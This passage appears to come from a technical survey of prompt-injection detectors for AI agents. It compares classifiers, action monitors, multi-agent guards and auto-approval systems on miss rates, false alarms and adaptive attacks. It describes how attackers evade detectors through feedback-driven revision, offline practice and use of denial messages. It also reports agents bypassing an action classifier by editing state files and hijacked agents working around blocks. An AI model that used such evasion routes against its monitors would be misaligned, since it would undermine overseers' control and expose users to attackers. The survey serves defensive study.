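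The smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, has a respectable AUC but catches nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 80% recall, its precision implies about seven false alarms among the 500 harmless conversations, or roughly 1.5%, so its recall goes from 0% to 80% when the permitted false-alarm rate rises by about half a percentage point. The model probably gives the same top score to hundreds of conversations, including a few harmless ones, so no threshold can separate them. To catch 95% of mismatches, it would have to flag about 42% of harmless conversations.

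It is also the fastest model in the table, so a developer might choose it to keep an agent responsive. But its median time of 1.2 seconds exceeds Copilot Studio's one-second limit. If a developer connected any of these models to Copilot Studio through a web service, more than half of the replies would arrive too late.

The other models' scores are near-perfect partly because the test is easy. In OpenAI's published example, the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting and the agent also retrieves the user's bank accounts. The running example is harder because the user did ask for an email, and only the value in the "bcc" field is wrong. OpenAI tells the detector not to flag related actions that help achieve the goal. The results don't show how it handles a call to a suitable tool with one wrong value.

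When the detector checks what a tool returns, it flags private or extra data unrelated to the request. This could cause false alarms in ordinary business systems, where a customer record usually contains much more than the email address the agent needs.

### Attacks stored in one session and used in another

Many agents keep notes, files or memories between sessions. An attacker can get the agent to save something that does no harm until a later session. In the running example, the planted sentence might lead the agent to save a note that John Doe's correspondence should be copied to the outside address. A week later, a new session would load the note from the agent's own memory.

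In June 2026, Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* They built 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance and ran them with five models. In each case, the agent first received the hostile request. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the stored data, and began a new session with a harmless request. On average, 42% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish.

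They also ran four detectors on the hostile text, when it first arrived and again when the later session loaded it:

| Detector | Detected when stored | Detected when reused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |

The second column includes only attacks that the agent had stored and then loaded again, so PIGuard's increase from 14.8% to 36.2% may partly reflect the selection of cases. Xie and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail because their developers designed them for single interactions. The wording of the attacks may matter just as much, since Prompt Guard 2 also missed almost all the instructions that Chen and colleagues had inserted into web pages, in a test that didn't involve storage. A fairer comparison would use the same wording in a single session.

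None of the four detectors checks proposed actions against the user's request. An action detector might catch the blind copy a week later, since the user still hasn't asked for it. It would have more difficulty with attacks that plant false facts, because an agent that relies on a false fact may give the user a wrong answer without making any suspicious tool call. These attacks were the most successful in the study, working 74% of the time, compared with 36% for attacks that aimed to change the agent's actions.

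Halting the later session also doesn't remove a stored attack. The note stays in place and the next session may load it again, so someone has to find and remove it. Xie and colleagues found that text in files the agent loads automatically reached the model every time, while text the agent had to search for reached it about half the time.

### Attacks through files, terminals and other surfaces

Coding agents encounter untrusted text in many places besides web pages and emails. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that plants attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. It combines 40 realistic tasks with 56 attack scenarios. Across 19 models without any defence, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average. Success rates ranged from 5% for image processing tasks to 52% for technical writing.

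The comparison of defences used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 58.2%. Two general chat-safety models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, classified each piece of content as malicious or not. Software replaced any flagged content with a short notice and let the agent continue. With either model, attack success fell only to about 44%, pooled across surfaces.

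Attack success fell much further, to 14.3%, when Nguyen and colleagues put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow nothing else and repeated this after every step. The comparison isn't exact, because for most models this defence ran on only seven of the ten tasks, but it suggests that a general safety model outside the agent may help less than a change to the agent's own prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested two sets of fixed rules that check each command against what the user's task permits. In nine of ten comparisons, the rules made no measurable difference to attack success, and in the tenth, it rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. One of the two sets also severely reduced the share of tasks that most agents completed. Both designs had to be adapted to an agent that works entirely through shell commands, and it is much harder to write a rule for everything a shell command might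 do than for a "bcc" field. The researchers limit their conclusion to those adaptations.

Many successful attacks didn't disrupt the user's task. GPT-5 completed 94% of tasks while under attack, although 26% of the attacks succeeded. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary first step and then did the requested work. A detector that only looked for abandoned or failed tasks would miss such attacks.

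INFUSE's success rates depend on both the model and the software around it. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models, and only 102 (22%) worked again. The language model that scored the main results missed some successful attacks that people recognised, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

### Systems with several agents

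When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A planted instruction can therefore reach an agent that never read the hostile page. MAS-Guard, which researchers at Oracle published in October 2026, combines several detectors to deal with this. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe three types of check:

- Local checks inside each agent, in which a language model looks for injections in user messages and tool results, and decides whether the user's intent supports a sensitive tool call.
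- Fixed checks on the system, such as whether one agent may send messages to another.
- Topic checks on messages, in which a language model compares their content with a written description of the agent's role.

Each check can allow an event, send the agent advice, ask a person for confirmation, or block the event. If the checks disagree, the strictest response applies.

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on 6,615 attacks from six benchmarks, four of which involve several agents. With GPT-5.6-Terra driving the agents, MAS-Guard reduced attack success from 27.1% to 4.8%. LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit that also combines several detectors, reduced it only to 22.1%, and ToolSafe, a detector that specialises in tool calls, reduced it to 10.6%. MAS-Guard kept the completion of harmless tasks within the statistical margin of the unguarded system, but ToolSafe did not.

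One unusual benchmark strongly affects the overall figure. It supplies about a third of the attacks, which try to slow a model down by making it reason for longer, and MAS-Guard stopped all of them. Without that benchmark, attack success would have fallen from about 23% to about 7%.

On ACIArena, a benchmark in which hostile instructions spread from agent to agent, the local checks reduced attack success only from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding the topic checks reduced it to 12.0%. Across all six benchmarks, the fixed checks on their own reduced attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%.

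In one example, an agent was assigned to prepare a quiz for one student, but a request expanded the task to include access to every student's individual records. The local checks allowed the request and the messages followed permitted routes, but the topic check blocked the request because it went beyond the agent's role.

The topic checks need an accurate description of every agent's role. An AI coding agent wrote these descriptions for the tests, using each benchmark's documentation and a set of sample cases separate from the test cases. A company would have to write and maintain its own, and might have to do so without examples of the attacks it will face. MAS-Guard also can't look inside an agent that another company runs. It can block that agent's messages but can't undo what the agent has already done.

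### Comparison of the detector families

The table summarises how the families performed against fixed attacks. The entries describe tendencies in these tests, and individual products differ.

| Family | What it can see | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifiers (Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard) | One piece of text, without the user's task | Attacks worded like those in its training data | Everyday wording, long documents and stored notes; some also flag harmless text that contains typical attack words |
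| Language models that read content alongside the task (AgentWatcher) | The passages that influenced an action, the user's task, the proposed action and written rules | Instructions that don't belong to the task, including in long documents | Attacks from a source that the rules exempt; replies may arrive too late for a strict time limit |
| Screen readers (WebAgentGuard) | A screenshot, the page's text and the user's instruction | Visible injections on web pages, including some from unfamiliar sources | About one attack in ten from unfamiliar sources; anything that reaches the agent by another route |
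| Action detectors (OpenAI's tool-call check) | The user's goal and the proposed tool call; in OpenAI's case, also what the tool returns | Tool calls unrelated to the request | Attacks that lead to a false answer without a suspicious call; its recall for a suitable tool with one wrong value is unknown |
| Topic checks between agents (part of MAS-Guard) | Messages between agents and a description of each agent's role | Requests that go beyond an agent's role | About half of the attacks that spread from agent to agent; anything that happens inside an agent it can't inspect |

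## Tests with attackers who know the detector

An attacker who can revise their attacks keeps the ones that get past the detector, so the attack that reaches the agent is one the detector is bad at catching. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, describes fixed attack sets as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution".

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, one of the small text classifiers, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of attacks succeeded after six rounds of revision. The attacker didn't know which defence was in use and saw only how often each version had worked.

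A good score against fixed attacks may not be due to the detector. When the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so any detector added to that agent would have appeared excellent.

### What an adaptive test has to state

The result of an adaptive test depends on how much help the attacker gets. Readers need to know four things before they can interpret it:

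- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the detector. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, attackers who see its output and scores, and attackers who see only its final output.
- **Queries:** how many times the attacker can try an attack on the protected agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, allow up to ten for each web page.
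- **Feedback:** what the attacker learns from each try. In Ma and colleagues' test it was a count of successes, while Zhang and colleagues supplied the defence's own explanations.
- **Criterion of success:** what counts as a win, and over how many tries. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, report both the attack success rate and "Success@N", the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds.

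### Twelve defences overcome

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

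Four of the 12 defenses were stand-alone detectors. An automated search that received the detector's score and verdict after each try succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The 71% is much higher than the 28% that Ma and colleagues reported, probably in part because this attacker had more feedback and a larger budget. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues add that the detectors could not have flagged many of the successful texts without raising far more false alarms, which fits the bound on combined error.

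Keeping a detector's design secret helped only a little. MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% when the attacker knew its full design.

More than 500 people in an online competition collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A detector that stops an automated attack may therefore still fail against a skilled person.

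These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and the procedures differ. The figures also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be overcome at all.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because detectors are relatively easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks matter in practice because a single text planted on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page, though its author can't easily tune it to each agent's detector.

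### When any alarm ends the run

Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark AdaptiveVPI in November 2026. It has 360 attack pages based on ten real websites. Any alarm from a detector ends the run, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as downloading a file, before the first alarm.

The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its internal parameters. After at most ten queries, the researchers tested the most effective page in three new runs. On average, the attacks succeeded in about 92% of those runs, both for agents that see only the screen and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. These averages include defences that only add instructions to the agent's prompt and never raise an alarm. Excluding those defences, the averages are 92% for screen-only agents and 90% for the others.

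The 92% should be compared with the fixed pages' success rate against agents with no defence, which was already about 90%. The table gives success rates for three of the detectors. WARD-2B reads the page and the user's task, SnapGuard analyses the screenshot, and DeAction compares each proposed action with the task.

| Defence | Screen-only agent: fixed | Screen-only agent: adaptive | Agent with page elements: fixed | Agent with page elements: adaptive |
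|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | Not applicable | 89.3% | Not applicable |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

WARD-2B raised few alarms even on the fixed attack pages, so adapting the attacks could make little difference. SnapGuard is the clearest example of a detector that looked effective until the attacker revised the attacks. For agents that receive page elements, DeAction held up best against adapted attacks, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. All the agents in the main test used a small model with eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might have resisted more of the attacks on its own.

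Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0%, but the detector flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for screen-only agents and 77% for other agents, up from 1% for both. The attack success rates they report for WARD-2B before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the 0% probably doesn't include attackers who revised their pages against the retrained detector.

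### Defences that have held up so far

The best results under adaptive testing come from systems that restrict what the agent may do and don't depend on recognising hostile text. Progent checks each tool call against permissions that a language model writes for the user's task. CaMeL and ROPE track where each value came from and keep untrusted values out of sensitive actions.

Ma and colleagues tested all three. Against Progent, 7.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. PIGuard reduced it by a quarter to a half on every model, although Wang and colleagues had measured a loss of only two points on the same benchmark. Ma and some of the other researchers who ran this test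 also developed ROPE.

The text classifiers were weakest when the user's request left the most for the agent to decide from the content it read. With PIGuard in place, 17% of adaptive attacks succeeded when the request specified the action and all its details, and 54% succeeded when it left the choice of action to that content. "Send an email to the customer" falls between these two kinds of request because the agent has to look up the address. A rule like ROPE's, which allows a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user, would block the outsider's address in the running example. It would also block John Doe's address, which comes from the same record, so the company would have to make an exception for that field.

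*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Progent. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the researchers used one hand-written attack template on a small model and suspect that their changes to the attack made the agent itself less likely to obey it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under fixed attack from 45% to 27%.

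One defence that rewrites content has partly held up. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built the Sanitizer, a language model that removes suspected instructions from each tool output before the agent reads it. No attacks in the first fixed set succeeded, but the success rate rose to 30% after they added a second fixed set and ten rounds of revision using feedback from the defence. Against PromptArmor, a comparable defence, the rate rose from 8% to 75.5%. Almost all of that increase came from the second fixed set, so a broader collection of fixed attacks would have exposed PromptArmor's weakness without any adaptation.

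Auto mode has the strongest published result of any detector that can block actions. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5. The results for an earlier model, Opus 4.8, show more about the safeguards because that model was easier to attack. Attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards, and in one scenario with auto mode.

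Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but doesn't say that the attackers revised their attacks against auto mode itself. Veganmosfet (2026) set out to do that in August, in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*. Even if the evaluation was adaptive, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Willison (2026) likewise cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed at a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in general but sees real improvement in specific cases.

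### What halting changes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Halting an agent ends only that run, and the attacker may be able to try again on another. Suppose an attacker uses a company's web form to plant sentences in customer records. Each submission has a 2% chance of getting past the detector, and every failure raises an alarm. If the company only halts the affected run, the attacker can keep submitting, and the chance that at least one of 50 submissions gets past the detector is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If the software closes the form after three alarms, the chance is 6%.

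Treating attempts as independent assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure. The last column of the table shows the results if each attempt instead raises the next one's chance of success by two percentage points.

| Response to alarms | Attempts | Success if p stays at 2% | Success if p rises by 2 points each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End each run, but leave the form open | 50 | 64% | 100% |
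| Alert someone, who closes the form after ten attempts | 10 | 18% | 69% |
| Close the form automatically after three alarms | 3 | 6% | 12% |

Halting the agent hinders repeated attacks only if it removes something the attacker needs. Ending a run or a conversation does not do this if the next planted record starts a new one. In AdaptiveVPI, every alarm ended a run, but the attacker could still use all ten queries. An alert can do more if someone reads it. An attacker who succeeds in 2% of attempts needs 50 attempts on average, which would set off about 49 alarms. A security team could still overlook them among thousands of false alarms.

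Published success rates for repeated attacks are lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, while the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in a single scenario out of 14. At the average rate of 0.54%, the formula predicts that 200 attempts per scenario would break about nine scenarios.

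An average success rate per attempt can hide one task that is quite easy to attack. Anthropic's coding test had 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. For one model, Anthropic's probes, which scan tool outputs, cut the success rate per attempt from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to four. For another model, Mythos 5, the probes barely changed the rate per attempt, and the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11, which may be chance. Repeated attempts can also defeat weaker combinations of model and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.6 operating a computer, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 79% of the time without safeguards and 57% with them.

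### What a block reveals

A block can also raise p, because it may help the attacker revise. In an indirect injection, the attacker often can't see the block or the reason for it. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker can count only successes, such as payments that arrive, and with only that feedback the attacker still defeated PIGuard more than a quarter of the time. The attackers in the other tests received scores or full explanations, which few real deployments would give an outsider.

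An agent that anyone can use, such as a public chatbot, is more exposed because the attacker can pose as a customer and read whatever the agent reports. Operators can limit this by showing users a general message and keeping the detailed reason in the logs. CAEP already has separate fields for the two. Withholding the reason from the agent is harder. When Claude Code names the rule that a blocked call broke, an agent following planted instructions receives that information too.

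Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Both obstacles shrink if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tuned attack pages on one agent, then tried them on two others with the same defences. The pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time, averaged over the defences. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test attacks against it in private. The company using it would not see the failed attempts, so its alarms and lockouts could not respond until the attacker submitted a version that already worked.

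## Measurements from working agents: false alarms and the cost of halting

A detector can miss attacks, and it can also interrupt harmless work, which makes up almost everything a working agent does. Some companies that build agents and detectors have published figures on how often these interruptions happen, mostly for their own products.

### OpenAI's Operator monitor

The earliest detailed public figures for a detector that halts a working agent appear to be those in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), from January 2025. Operator used a web browser on its user's behalf by looking at screenshots and controlling a cursor and keyboard. A separate monitor checked the screen and paused the agent if it suspected an injection. OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall and reported two results:

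- On 77 injection attempts from sessions in which testers attacked the system, the monitor had a recall of 99% and a precision of 90%. It missed one borderline attempt, which Operator itself did not fall for.
- On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it raised 46 false alarms.

One miss in 77 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The monitor's 99% recall may also overstate how well it catches new attacks. OpenAI raised recall from 79% to 99% in a day after one testing session turned up new attacks. Developers can evidently update a separate detector quickly, but this one missed about a fifth of the attempts before the update.

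The monitor also made up for some of the model's weaknesses. OpenAI tested the final model on 31 attack scenarios that had worked against older versions, and 23% of them still succeeded. Reviewers judged only one of those successful attacks truly concerning, and the monitor caught it.

### How false alarms accumulate

The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, a false-alarm rate of 0.34% per screen. If these errors are independent, the formula for repeated attack attempts applies to them too, and the monitor would wrongly pause about 15% of 50-screen tasks and 49% of 200-screen tasks at least once.

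Errors probably aren't independent, because an agent often takes several screenshots of the same page. If a few unusual pages caused most of the 46 false alarms, the monitor would interrupt fewer tasks than the formula predicts but might interrupt some of them repeatedly. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the 46 screens came from.

### Why a precision of 90% can become 3%

Suppose one screen in 10,000 contained an attack. This is only an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't report how common attacks were. With the measured recall and false-alarm rate, a million screens would produce these results:

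| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens with an attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless screens | 3,356 | 996,544 | 999,900 |
| Total | 3,455 | 996,545 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 3,455 alarms, or about 3%, would be real.

The reported 90% precision comes from a test set in which attacks were far more common. The monitor caught 76 of the 77 attempts, so 90% precision implies about eight false alarms. OpenAI separately counted the 46 harmless screens that the monitor flagged. They can't be part of the 90% figure, because 76 real alarms out of 122 would give a precision of 62%.

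The monitor would reach 90% precision in normal use only if about one screen in 34 contained an attack. If attacks stayed at one screen in 10,000, reaching 90% precision would require cutting false alarms to one per 91,000 harmless screens, about 300 times fewer than the monitor raised. Improving recall would hardly help, because it is already close to 100%.

### What replaced the monitor

OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025 but left the monitor unchanged. In its update, OpenAI (2025) called the monitor the primary layer of defence against injection. On 17 July, OpenAI integrated Operator's core functions into ChatGPT agent, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions "multiple automated monitors and filters" against injection but gives no error rates for them.

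OpenAI's next browsing product was Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards, again without figures on alarms. OpenAI has since closed Atlas. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reports that Atlas's features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, and that OpenAI introduced a browser running on its own servers. The Operator figures therefore come from an older monitor, and the safeguards in OpenAI's current browsing products may perform quite differently.

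### Auto mode's error rates by stage

Anthropic published error rates for the quick first stage of auto mode's action classifier and for both stages together.

| Sample | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

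The second stage makes the classifier much more practical by reducing the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checked calls from 99% to 18%, if errors are independent. But the classifier then lets through about three times as many of the synthetic data thefts. The 17% corresponds to nine misses among the 52 actions, and with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

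None of the three samples measures injection directly. The first shows how often the classifier interferes with ordinary work. In the second, the agent went too far while trying to help, and no attacker was involved. The third, a set of synthetic data thefts, comes closest because attackers often use injections to obtain private data, but Anthropic doesn't say that planted text prompted any of the thefts. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, though it expects the same checks to help against injection.

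Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier could make the same mistake with an injection. In the running example, the user asked for an email to the customer, so the classifier could wrongly treat the blind copy as part of that request.

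### Actions the classifier never sees

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. They gave the agent 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stored files. The user's general intention was clear, but the exact targets often were not, and forbidden targets were close to permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

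| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits the classifier never saw | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they chose requests at the limit of what the user had authorised. A language model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

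The 93 file edits show a gap in coverage. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project directory because developers can normally review and undo them later. In this test, the directory contained files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command to delete something, it often edited these files instead. These edits bypassed the classifier, though the agent was not trying to evade it, and improving the classifier would not have prevented them.

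The test involved no injections, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether the gap matters for injection attacks. The gap could matter because auto mode approves an edit in the project directory whether the user or planted text prompted it. Anthropic's content probe might warn the agent about the planted text, but nothing would block the edit.

Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. It was stricter with requests concerning high-impact systems, such as those a company's customers use. It missed 75% of unsafe actions on these systems, compared with 88% on low-impact systems, but its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 35% compared with 9%.

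### Newer figures from 2026

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how this worked inside OpenAI:

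- Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Some of the seven denials were presumably correct, but even if all of them were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the things OpenAI tracks but don't publish the override rate, which would show how often users thought a denial was wrong.

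Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious and often agreed with the decision to allow them.

Auto-review did less well in a test of complete agents that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. That is a reduction of about 70%, much less than a recall of 99.3% might suggest. But the recall figure came from different attacks, and some attacks in this test may not have required the agent to leave the sandbox, in which case Auto-review would never have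 checked them. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

In the same test, none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models without any safeguards, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector works. In a separate, more informative exercise with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

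Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce the same figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per checked call, a session with 26 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one. To interpret the 10%, Anthropic would need to know how many of Gusto's denials were correct.

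Apollo Research sells a detector for Claude Code and Codex, and its *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the detector blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in daily use. On synthetic cases covering injection and other failures, the detector caught 92.9% of the most severe actions and blocked none of the benign ones. The company estimates that the detector adds 6–8% to an agent's running time.

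Checking an action delays the agent even when the verdict is right. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) describes CAPER, a system that gives an approving model a short report on what a command would do. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and 5% took more than 6.4 seconds. At 3.2 seconds each, checking all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example would take almost nine hours, while checking only the 720 that left the sandbox would take 38 minutes. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to exempt some actions, although Ji and colleagues' results show the risk of exempting the wrong ones.

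### The case for returning a denial

Anthropic argues for letting the agent continue after a denial mainly because this makes false alarms tolerable. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of ending early if every false alarm ended the session. If the agent can continue, it only has to retry once for each false alarm.

The available evidence suggests that agents often recover. Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its denials. *Shall We Approve?* describes two tasks in which the requested command would also have done hidden damage, by overwriting source code in the first and deleting three database tables in the second. In both cases, CAPER blocked the command and gave a reason, and the agent then completed the task safely. In the second task, it backed up the database and ran only the part of the command that the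 user needed. An immediate halt would also have prevented the damage, but the user would have had to finish the job.

In these cases, however, the agent was still working for its user. A hijacked agent could use the same explanation to help the attacker.

### The case for an immediate halt

Anthropic argues that an agent can try again after a false alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and explains that its persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to that model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

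Returning a denial is also safe only if the detector checks what the agent does next. In Ji and colleagues' test, 37% of the agent's changes never reached the classifier. An agent looking for another route after a denial might therefore find one that the classifier doesn't check. If the agent is already obeying an attacker, it may also ignore Claude Code's instruction not to work around a block.

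Finally, an alarm about one action can also be evidence that an injection has taken over the agent. In an example from Apollo Research, a hijacked agent asks to read a file of passwords and keys. Reading the file doesn't leak anything, but the agent's next step probably will. Apollo's detector therefore rates an action as more severe if it suggests that the user no longer controls the agent, and Apollo recommends blocking such actions even when the immediate damage would be small.

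OpenAI combines the two approaches. According to its *Auto-review*, Codex returns each denial to the agent but ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. In OpenAI's internal example, Auto-review denied about 1% of requests. At that rate, 50 reviews would produce half a denial on average, so ten would be a strong sign that something was wrong. A limit based on recent denials suits long runs better than Auto mode's limit of 20 denials per session, which false alarms alone would reach after about 5,000 checked calls on average.

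In Codex, users can also approve one retry of a denied action, which Auto-review checks again. This makes a false alarm less disruptive without giving the agent general permission to repeat the action.

### Pausing for a person

Pausing the agent, as Operator's monitor did, seems to avoid the choice between denying an action and halting the agent. The run stops, but a person can restart it if the alarm is false. This works only if the person notices when an alarm is real.

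Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

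These were routine permission prompts, and people might pay more attention to a rare warning about an attack. But if only 3% of the warnings were real, as in the example with Operator's monitor, users would probably learn to dismiss them. A pause is also of little use if nobody is there to respond, and an agent that stops at midnight on a false alarm may do nothing until morning.

### Choosing by expected cost

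Once a detector has raised an alarm and the software has blocked the call, the operator can compare the cost of halting with the harm the agent might still do. Halting is cheaper on average if:

q × m × D > H

- q is the chance that the alarm is real.
- m is the chance that, if it is real, the agent will later get a harmful action past the detector.
- D is the cost of that harm.
- H is how much more a halt costs than a denial, including lost work and the time someone spends checking and restarting the agent.

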